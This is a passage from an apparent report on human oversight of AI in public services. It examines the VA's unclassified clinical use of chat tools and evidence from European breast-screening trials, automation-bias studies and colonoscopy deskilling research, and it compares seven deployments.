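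Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. That number probably comes from adding the 10,997 and 4,835 active users of two internal discussion sites, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026). Some people may have used both sites, and someone who joins a discussion about AI is not necessarily using it on patients.

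### How a use of AI becomes "high-impact"

The White House Office of Management and Budget set the rules for federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum. An agency must treat a use of AI as high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, their access to public services, or their health and safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as such a basis for diagnosing patients, assessing their risk or treating them. For a high-impact use, the agency must:

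- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the results to expect in real use;
- complete an impact assessment, have somebody who did not help develop the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
- monitor performance and look for harm;
- train the people who operate the system, and assess them;
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
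- give affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. They must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Neither the memorandum nor the EU's duties on deployers specify what share of errors human oversight must catch.

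Each agency classifies its own AI uses through a process set up by its chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. At a September 2025 hearing, VA's chief AI officer at the time, Charles Worthington, promised Congress that the department would "aggressively deploy" the technology and that it would have strong controls (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). One person can sincerely want both, but an official who wants quick adoption has a reason not to label a use high-impact, because that label brings months of testing. The memorandum requires an independent review of high-impact uses, but this does not help if nobody has classified the use as high-impact.

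Agencies can easily overlook general-purpose tools because they classify AI by use, and a chat tool has no fixed set of uses. A nurse can use the same chat window to rewrite an email and summarize a psychiatric history. An agency that thinks of the tool as office software will reasonably conclude that the risk is low. It can also argue that a draft note is not a decision. After the inspector general's first warning, a VA official said that clinicians use AI only as "a support tool" and that VA staff always make the decisions about care, according to *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* in Nextgov/FCW.

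That reply does not settle the classification, because under the memorandum a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it. The classification depends on how heavily the decision relies on the output. A doctor who meets a patient at 3 a.m. and has read only a summary of his record relies on it for nearly everything, while a doctor who has treated him for ten years may hardly need it.

### Two labels for similar work

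VA had already accepted this reasoning when it classified another tool, its Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. The scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the note. Most of the clinical prompts in the shared app did a similar job.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical task | Drafts a note from a live appointment | Draft notes and summaries from whatever the user enters |
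| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Access in 2025 | Pilots at selected facilities | Copilot Chat for all employees; VA GPT by sign-up |
| Testing for clinical work | Before deployment | No central evaluation of prompts or output |
| Monitoring | Ongoing checks for poor performance and harm | No measure of clinical use |

VA planned to pilot the AI scribe at ten facilities, according to GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*. ClearanceJobs, a careers site, reported that veterans must consent to its use and that clinicians review and edit each draft before it enters the record. The White House memorandum exempts small pilots from the minimum practices under certain conditions, but VA applied them to the scribe. VA announced a gradual expansion in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful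 pilots*). One supplier, Abridge, won a place on a contract worth $775.7 million (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*).

VA OIG lists the scribe's safeguards but gives no results from the testing or monitoring, so it is unclear how well they work. The comparison shows that the procedures differ, but not whether the scribe makes fewer errors.

VA labeled most of the AI uses in its latest public inventory high-impact (215 of 367). U.S. Medicine, a newspaper for federal clinicians, reports that 253 of the 367 were in the health service and that 68 percent of those were high-impact. The inventory also had a category for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, a decision that requires a written explanation. VA listed no uses in that category. The inventory therefore records no case in which VA presumed clinical drafting with a chat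 tool to be high-impact and then gave reasons for exempting it.

### What the inspector general examined

The inspectors began work in October 2025, lost more than three weeks to a government shutdown, and held their last interview in February 2026. They read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health service and the technology office. They do not describe interviewing front-line clinicians or comparing AI-drafted notes with what patients had said. Their evidence about how VA managed the tools is therefore much stronger than their evidence about whether patients were at risk.

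In January 2026, VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) warned the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the department's health service, that it had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of AI chat tools. OIG considered the problem urgent enough to report in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) before finishing the review. Worthington and the acting director of VHA's National AI Institute, which had three staff, were driving VA's work on AI in health care through an "informal collaboration". They had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety before giving clinicians the tools, although VA policy makes that center one of the two offices that oversee patient-safety programs.

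The center's AI lead told the inspectors that the center had tried to get involved and had secured one meeting with the health service's digital office, but that other approaches had not led to a joint working group. "Patient safety should be involved … even for awareness," the lead said. The health service's written guidance on the appropriate clinical use of VA GPT was still a draft in the version the inspectors cite. Clinicians were thus allowed to enter patient information before the department had decided how they should use the output.

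VA's AI leaders defended the light oversight by comparing the chat tools to search engines. VA OIG rejected the analogy because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool combines and rewrites its sources. A doctor who finds a dosage through a search engine can see who published it, but a doctor reviewing a drafted note cannot tell from the text whether a sentence came from the transcript, came from the model's training or was made up.

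The leaders also said they had prioritized quick access over safeguards they considered impractical. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The White House memorandum similarly tells agencies to let officials at the lowest *appropriate* level accept risks. But it refers to trained officials who are accountable for the AI use, whereas VA's leaders emphasized the responsibility of individual users. Doctors cannot test a model or monitor its errors across a hospital in the time between appointments.

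The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. They checked its output against the originals and accepted full responsibility for the text. They did not consider this a high-impact use, because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. VA's leaders could say much the same about a note drafted with a chat tool. However, the inspectors used standardized prompts that colleagues had evaluated, and they worked with the source documents in front of them, while VA did not require its clinicians to do either.

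### What checking a draft involves

A draft can contain a false statement, which researchers call a hallucination, or omit something important. For example, it might state that a patient has no drug allergies when nobody asked him. A careful doctor can catch this error by asking how she knows each sentence is true.

An omission is harder to find. Suppose the patient mentioned on his way out that he had stopped taking his blood thinner, and the draft leaves this out. Every sentence in the draft is correct, so the doctor can notice the problem only if she remembers the remark or checks the transcript. If she signs the note, the next doctor may assume that the patient is still protected against clots. That doctor may also paste the note into a chat tool for a summary, which will lack the same fact.

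The task also depends on who gathered the information. A doctor who has just seen the patient can compare the draft with her memory of the visit, but one who asks for a summary of 200 pages by other people would have to read them all to check for omissions, which is the work she was trying to avoid. VA's stricter safeguards therefore covered the scribe, whose drafts are relatively easy to check because the clinician was in the room, but not the summaries that clinicians produce with the chat tools.

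VA OIG takes its error rates from a May 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, who tested language models on clinical documentation. The hallucination rate was 1.5 percent, and 44 percent of the hallucinations were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The models also omitted 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were major.

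Even these small percentages can add up to several serious errors over a few notes, because each note has many sentences. Suppose that the hallucination rate also applies to sentences, that each draft has 30 sentences, and that each appointment produces 100 sentences of relevant information. Ten drafts would then contain about two major hallucinations (300 × 0.015 × 0.44) and about six major omissions (1,000 × 0.035 × 0.17). At these lengths, major omissions would be more common than major hallucinations, and a doctor is less likely to find them by reading the draft.

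The figures may not apply to VA, because Asgari and colleagues did not study its clinicians or tools, and newer models may make fewer errors. Prompts also affect the error rate, and VA's clinicians write their own. VA could test the most popular shared prompts on a fixed set of transcripts, which would be much easier than testing every use of a chat tool. VA OIG suggests organized testing of this kind.

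A hospital also cannot work out from the error rate for drafts how many errors remain after review. VA has no figure for how many errors its clinicians catch. Counting their edits would not give that figure, because a doctor who rewrites a sentence may be correcting a fact or only improving the style. For the same reason, the override rate, already a weak measure for scores, is even weaker for prose. VA could measure what clinicians miss by giving them realistic drafts with known errors and counting how many remain when they sign.

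Human review sometimes catches errors. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, especially services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. One described a social worker who had asked Copilot to summarize an assessment and found that the summary "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that the person concerned might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. The story is second-hand and does not include how large the discrepancy was. A completely different summary is also the easiest kind of error to notice. The same social worker might well have accepted a summary that was accurate except for one missing sentence about a risk at home.

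### No AI errors among 180,000 reports

VA hospitals record medical errors and near misses in a system they share with the military's Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The VA Office of Inspector General searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

This is weak evidence that the tools are safe. Suppose a patient gets the wrong dose because a drafted note left out a change of prescription. A patient-safety manager may accurately file the case as a medication error. To connect it with the chat tool, someone would have to know that the doctor had used one, think to ask about it, and record the answer. The form had no AI category to prompt the question. The patient-safety center had asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add one but had received no formal decision. The center's AI lead told the inspectors that the issue was "very tricky" and that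 they didn't have "the best answer yet."

The complete absence of reports mentioning AI is still informative. If staff had mentioned it in only one report in 10,000, there would be about 18 such reports a year. Either harmful errors were very rare or, more likely given these obstacles, staff did not recognize or record AI's role.

VA also has no way to identify which notes clinicians wrote with AI. If it discovered that a popular prompt tended to drop allergies from summaries, it could warn people to stop using the prompt but could not find the affected patients. Allegheny County, by contrast, could rerun old reports on corrected data after it discovered a fault. Labelling each AI-drafted note with the tool, prompt and date would let VA search for those patients. The labels would depend on clinicians' honesty if clinicians had to add them, and copying text from one program to another would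 remove them unless VA connected the programs.

### The case for giving everyone access

Doctors and nurses have long complained that they spend too much time on paperwork. Worthington told Congress that users of VA's secure tool reported saving more than two hours a week. A year later the acting chief AI officer, Kimberly McManus, said that some employees saved up to six, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*. McManus has also said that "there is risk of not deploying technology". Delay could mean that a busy clinic sees fewer veterans, or that a doctor looks at the keyboard instead of the patient.

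The time saved is hard to judge. The two-hour figure comes from users' own estimates and covers employees in general, who may be writing performance reviews or meeting agendas. It also presumably includes only the checking they already do. A clinician who drafts 60 notes a week and saves two hours gains two minutes a note. If properly comparing each note with the transcript takes two minutes longer than the glance she gives the note now, she saves no time. If her managers have come to expect the extra time, she will find it hard to use those minutes for checking.

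A stronger argument for access is that staff will use AI whether or not their employer provides it. Several people told Lyu and colleagues that British council employees were using ChatGPT "secretly" or "unsafely" and pasting in confidential case notes. One spoke of well over a thousand users a month on a council's network. National guidance barred civil servants from entering such material, but an interviewee described the local policy as full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Lyu and colleagues argue that when organizations are cautious and slow to offer a safe alternative, staff turn to riskier workarounds. In a 2025 survey they cite, only 3 percent of responding councils had completely banned generative AI on their devices.

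These interviews make the argument plausible but do not measure what happens after a ban. Lyu and colleagues chose interviewees who worked on AI in public services, and such people may be more likely than most to think the greatest danger is moving too slowly.

VA addresses privacy by telling staff never to enter veterans' data into unapproved services and by giving them approved ones. In their slides, the librarians distinguish the approved tools from others, such as Perplexity, that staff may open but may not use with patient data. They also remind staff to check every output for errors and missing information. These measures are sensible and probably keep some medical records out of public chatbots. But a secure tool can omit a blood thinner as easily as a public one, and approval may lead clinicians to assume that VA has tested the tool for clinical use. One VA AI leader told the inspectors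 that the two tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

VA could keep access wide and still have clinical safeguards by letting everyone use the tools for office work and permitting specific clinical uses as it tests them. Some clinicians would ignore the limits, but they would have less reason to if common tasks, such as drafting a note from a transcript, were among the first permitted.

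### What VA has promised for April 2027

The January warning had some effect. VA's AI leaders gave the patient-safety center a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the center resumed its effort to add AI to the reporting system. In June the inspector general made three recommendations. The health service accepted two and agreed with the other "in principle".

| Recommendation to the health service | Its response |
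|---|---|
| Define permissible clinical uses, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle; it will write guidance with technical controls, quality checks and penalties for inappropriate use |
| Evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools | Agreed; it will write guidance on testing, monitoring and training for clinical use |
| Include AI in patient-safety programs and train staff to report AI-related events | Agreed; the patient-safety center is leading changes to the reporting systems and developing educational material |

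The target for all three is April 2027, about 15 months after the first warning. VA OIG did not ask the department to suspend clinical use in the meantime. That was defensible, since it had no evidence that any patient had been harmed and a suspension might have sent some clinicians to public chatbots. But it leaves clinicians with much the same duty to check the tools' output and little more help in doing so. Some of the officials who would have to answer for a missed deadline have also left. Worthington announced his departure in March, and the under secretary who signed the response resigned in July, Bureaucracy Times reports.

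The planned penalties could make errors harder to find. Managers need some way to deal with a doctor who signs drafts unread. But a clinician who can be punished for misusing a chat tool takes a risk by reporting that she missed its mistake, and she may leave the tool out of the report. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits VA's medical facilities, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. VA has not said whether its new category for AI errors will work that way.

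## Breast-cancer screening: human review tested as part of the system

The VA let doctors draft notes with chat tools without measuring how many errors the doctors missed. The evidence on breast-cancer screening in Europe is much better, because researchers have tested radiologists and software together on real patients and then followed the patients to see which cancers had been missed. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers while doing far less reading. But in other experiments, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

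### Double reading and where software can join it

Screening programs X-ray the breasts of women without symptoms. Nearly all the images, called mammograms, are normal, and a radiologist may read hundreds a week. To catch more cancers, many programs have two radiologists read each woman's images independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the group still has doubts, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests, such as an ultrasound scan and perhaps a biopsy. British clinics have a similar step called arbitration.

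The software in these studies uses machine learning, mostly neural networks trained on past mammograms. A screening program can bring it in at different points:

- The software sorts examinations by risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest, and one reads the rest.
- The software replaces one of the two readers. If it disagrees with the remaining radiologist, people arbitrate.
- The software prompts a radiologist who has called a suspicious image normal, and the radiologist decides whether to look into it.

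### More cancers found with fewer readings in Sweden

The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), mainly tested the use of AI to sort examinations for single or double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

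The detection and recall figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI. The other figures come from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round.

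| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group, which implies that only about one examination in nine had a second reader.

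Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. The researchers aimed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent. They estimated a 12 percent reduction, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial narrowly met its aim. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower (82 against 93), but chance could explain the difference.

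It is also unclear how much women benefit from the extra cancers found at screening. With about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening would probably have found many of the remaining cancers at a later round, so some women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Other women may have been treated unnecessarily for cancers that would never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

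Most women in the AI group had one human reviewer instead of two, and the measured results were at least as good. Omitting the second reviewer evidently makes little difference for many examinations, provided the software can identify which ones. If the software gives a low score to an examination that shows a cancer, only one person has the chance to notice the cancer.

### A prompt that comes after the radiologist's decision

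The German study, PRAIM, tested AI prompts to radiologists. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could choose a viewing program with AI or their usual one without it. The study counted a woman in the AI group if at least one radiologist read her images with AI.

The AI software tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone had read them. It also acted as a safety net for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist read these without any marks, and the software showed a warning and pointed to the suspicious area only if the radiologist called the images normal. The radiologist could then change the decision or reject the warning.

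| Step | Examinations in the AI group |
|---|---|
| All examinations | 260,739 |
| Software rated the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist called them normal and saw the warning | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| The clinic recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Warnings appeared in fewer than one examination in 100, and about one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The software also gave no warning when the radiologist had already noticed the problem, whereas most of the correct sepsis alerts at Michigan concerned patients whom clinicians were treating anyway.

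Radiologists rejected just over half of the warnings, so they were not simply obeying the software. It was too early to know whether those rejections were correct, because a missed cancer may take years to appear. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check after two to three years. They also state that the 204 cancers would have gone undetected without the warnings. This is probably true of most of them, but the other radiologist may have found some independently.

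Overall, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3). More than half of the extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ. This early form of cancer has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, so overdiagnosis is again a possible concern.

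These estimates depend heavily on a statistical correction. In the raw data, the AI group had a higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, and the difference in detection was smaller. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the others, because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once, and notes made in it did not display properly at consensus conferences with colleagues who used other software. They therefore worked without the safety net on the examinations where it was most likely to help. The correction seems careful, and a check with a placebo comparison found almost no remaining bias, but some of the authors worked for the vendor, Vara, and MASAI's random assignment is more reliable.

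The "normal" tags may also have made radiologists less watchful. With the tags available, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software considered normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where nobody used the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. The numbers are small, so chance could explain the gap, and the two groups of women may have differed. But one would also expect a gap like this if some radiologists relaxed when they saw the tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 on those with neither a tag nor a warning.

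It is debatable whether people should read examinations that the software tags as normal. In the AI group, clinics recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had this tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, radiologists with AI would still have found about 17 percent more cancers than the control group, with 15 percent fewer recalls. A screening program might reasonably accept 1,905 recalls to find 20 cancers, but it should do so knowingly.

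### What happens when the software is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They showed the radiologists a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

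| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that automation bias affects radiologists at every level of experience, but not how much harm it causes in a clinic. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than a usable product would produce, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The table also compares good advice with bad advice. If good advice improved the ratings in the middle column, the drop overstates how much worse the radiologists did with bad advice than they would have done with none.

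A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested a real product. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with it. For cancers that the software had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. When the software marked something harmless, they were more often right with AI than without it (39 percent against 21). Readers can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, but when a cancer is unmarked they have no spot to check, and the lack of a mark may reassure them. Less experienced doctors may be more vulnerable to false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with brain scans, false marks made inexperienced readers much more suspicious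 of harmless findings, but very experienced readers judged just as many of them unremarkable as before.

Taib's test also contained far more software errors than normal practice would, and its result can be compatible with MASAI's. If 1,000 women have a cancer visible on a mammogram and the software fails to mark 100 of them, then at the rates in Taib's study, radiologists would find 39 of those 100 cancers instead of 71, a loss of 32. The program would still find more cancers overall if the marks raised detection among the other 900 by more than about four percentage points. A trial like MASAI measures this overall result, which already includes any harm from automation bias. But some of the women whose cancer the software missed would have been better off without AI.

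The balance could change if the software gets worse. If it missed 250 of the 1,000 cancers, radiologists would miss 80 that they would otherwise have found, and detection among the other 750 would have to rise by about 11 percentage points to compensate. Paola Clauser, a radiologist, warned in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

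### Overruling software that was right

Reviewers can also reject good advice. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took past mammograms from two London screening centers and replaced the second reader with Google software. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that needed it. The study included 45,602 women, whose records showed who had developed cancer in the following three years.

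The software detected some cancers early. Before arbitration, the radiologist and software together flagged 32 percent of the women who later had interval cancers, compared with 15 percent for two human readers. The arbitrators' decisions removed most of this advantage, reducing the figures to 9 and 6 percent respectively.

The arbitrators usually had good reasons for overruling the software. They rejected 93 of its correct recalls but also 2,307 incorrect ones, sparing about 25 healthy women a recall for each cancer they dismissed. In 36 of the 84 dismissed cases where the cancer's position was known, the software had marked the wrong place. The software also did not use earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare for signs of change. The combination with AI was about as accurate as two human readers. It needed 46 percent fewer initial readings but 53 percent more arbitrations,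 and Warren and colleagues estimate that it would save about 40 percent of reading time.

Skepticism toward software does not by itself improve final decisions. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four French radiologists annotations from a first reader, either a person or an AI system. The radiologists were about twice as likely to correct a mistake by the AI as one by a person. Yet their final decisions were 80.8 percent accurate after an AI reading, compared with 85.0 percent after a human one, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms than they could correct.

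Radiologists may also worry about blame. Sánchez notes that doctors could face liability for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice. He reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A consensus conference spreads responsibility across several people, but under MASAI's protocol most examinations have a single reader. That reader could become a moral crumple zone if nobody else looked because the software gave a low score.

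### Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

An organization that relies on doctors to check software needs doctors who can do the work without it. Researchers have mostly studied this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients when they used AI and in 40.4 percent when they didn't.

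In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors who had become used to such a system performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced AI into routine practice. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards.

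Detection may have fallen because the doctors had come to expect the software to direct their attention. But Sánchez points out that it might have been falling anyway, or that the season or differences between the patients might have affected it. For example, once AI was available, doctors may have used it for certain kinds of patients, which would have left a different mix for ordinary colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues still found the drop after adjusting for several differences, but they had not randomly assigned patients to the two periods.

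*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
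|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies measured slightly different things. The Polish doctors still used AI for some patients but not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it appears. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors even while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill, and a fall to about 23 percent is still consistent with the data. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice over an average of nearly two years, which could have masked a loss.

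If the Polish finding is right, a hospital could lose its human check without noticing. Its doctors would still have the authority to overrule the software and would still sign every report. They might agree with it more often, but managers could mistake this for an improvement in the software. The problem would emerge when the system went down or began to miss things and the hospital most needed the doctors' own judgment. Amsterdam was able to abandon Smart Check partly because its caseworkers still knew how to screen applications without it.

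New doctors may never acquire the skill in the first place. The radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM used AI from 2021 to 2023, when it was still new to most of them. Those studies can't show how well radiologists will catch the software's mistakes if they learned to read mammograms with its marks already on the screen.

### How far the screening results carry over

Breast screening is well suited to human review. The radiologist only has to decide whether to recall the woman, and can check the software's mark by looking at one part of an image. A biopsy shows within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, and follow-up reveals many of the cancers that screening missed. Staff in most other hospital departments do not learn about their mistakes so reliably. The radiologists are also specialists who read large numbers of images, and the German ones had training in what the tags and warnings meant.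 In PRAIM, they could reject a warning, spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that triggered one, and had colleagues to consult if they accepted it. The four conditions of effective oversight were therefore mostly in place, although practical drawbacks led some radiologists to avoid the AI viewer.

MASAI also tested the scores, the number of readers and the radiologists' decisions as a single procedure. A hospital that buys the same software but changes who reads which images is not using the procedure that the trial tested. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, notes that the randomized-trial evidence for higher detection comes from one trial, in one country, with one AI system. The software also needs local testing, not just installation. Installation may be easy. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, said the bar to getting started was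 "rather low" because a clinic only has to integrate the software into its existing computer systems. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's system silently at 12 sites, the images differed from those used to set its threshold, and the researchers had to recalibrate it.

Software updates can also change how the procedure works. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. In a later Norwegian study, that version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 percent. More women with cancer would get a second reader with version 2.1, but it was no better at giving high scores to interval cancers. Nobody has run MASAI again with version 2.1, and a new trial for every update would be impractical. A clinic can still check how many examinations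 each version sends to a second reader, and which known cancers it scores low.

The approach carries over best to other tasks where software points to something specific that a doctor can quickly verify. In a trial at four American stroke centers, software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the treatment team through a messaging app. Patients had their clots removed about 11 minutes sooner, but the trial was too small to show whether they recovered better. Sepsis alerts are harder to verify because there is no spot on an image to inspect and doctors disagree about who had sepsis. A workflow such as Sepsis Watch at least gives a particular nurse the time and duty to check.

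For open-ended diagnosis, the results so far are much less encouraging. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the chat model GPT-4 and some without. Those with the model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the doctors had no set procedure for using it. The model may also have helped less here because a doctor can check a mark on a mammogram at a glance but must redo much of the reasoning to check a diagnosis, so she can't easily tell when the model is right and she is wrong. The trial did not test this explanation. A hospital that had looked only at the model's own score would have expected its doctors to improve far more than they did.

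## What the cases share, where they differ and which remedies are proposed

Radiologists in Sweden's screening trial and aged-care assessors in Australia both use software that can be wrong, but they have very different chances of correcting it. The table compares the seven deployments.

| Deployment | What reviewers can know that the system does not | Power to change the result | Time and volume | Incentives and blame | Feedback on outcomes | Who can stop the system |
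|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged care, Australia | How the applicant copes at home, if the assessor visits | None over the level; staff can correct answers | Heavy caseloads, many telephone interviews | Department polices overrides and blames assessors for wrong levels | Mainly review requests and complaints | Health department, Parliament |
| Domestic violence, Spain | Details that the form leaves out | Officers can raise a score but not lower it | More than 100 victims per officer in some places | Raising a score creates work and needs a reason | No published results for raised scores | Interior ministry |
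| Child welfare, Allegheny County | The caller's story and the original records | Supervisors can depart from the default either way | About six minutes per decision in one observed session | Managers track overrides, which need written reasons | Little reaches screeners | County human services department |
| Welfare fraud, Amsterdam | Innocent explanations for a flagged file | Staff could clear a flag or refer an unflagged case | Nearly 1,600 applications in a pilot | City had publicly promised fairer treatment | Error counts by group | Alderman, who stopped it |
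| Sepsis alerts, US hospitals | The patient's condition at the bedside | Full | Frequent alerts, mostly false | The record shows who dismissed an alert | Later diagnosis, which many hospitals do not compile | Each hospital |
| Chat tools, US veterans' hospitals | What the patient said, if the clinician was there | Full | Saving time is the purpose | Clinician answers for the note; penalties planned | None specific to AI drafts | Department leaders |
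| Breast screening, Europe | Earlier images, in some programs | Full, often with colleagues | Large volumes, but few warnings | Possible liability for following or rejecting advice | Biopsies within weeks, missed cancers within years | Screening program |

### What separated the stronger cases from the weaker ones

Review worked best where staff had information that the software lacked and could quickly compare it with the output, as in Allegheny County and breast screening. Spanish officers have less to add to what is already on the form, and nurses cannot check a sepsis alert quickly. Authority alone therefore achieves little, but staff still need it, as Australia's assessors could make little use of their knowledge without it.

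None of these reviewers could switch off the system they were checking. Ministers, managers and an alderman could, but they did not see individual cases, so they relied on others to count the errors. Amsterdam's data scientists counted them deliberately. Australia's health department depended largely on complaints, and the veterans' department could not even find the notes its clinicians had drafted with AI.

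Breast screening looks like the most successful case partly because researchers measured it best. In Spain, Australia and the veterans' hospitals, nobody has published how many errors remain after review, so staff there may be doing better or worse than they seem. The deployments also differ in several ways at once, so it is impossible to say which condition mattered most.

The cases also differ in technology. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort systems into five classes, from hand-coded rules to agents that act by themselves. They found that 41 percent of the papers they examined drew broader conclusions than the system under study could support. A lesson about a risk score may not hold for a chat tool, because a chat tool can omit things in ways a score cannot. But simpler technology did not give reviewers more power,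 since the tightest restriction on staff applied to Australia's rules-based tool.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

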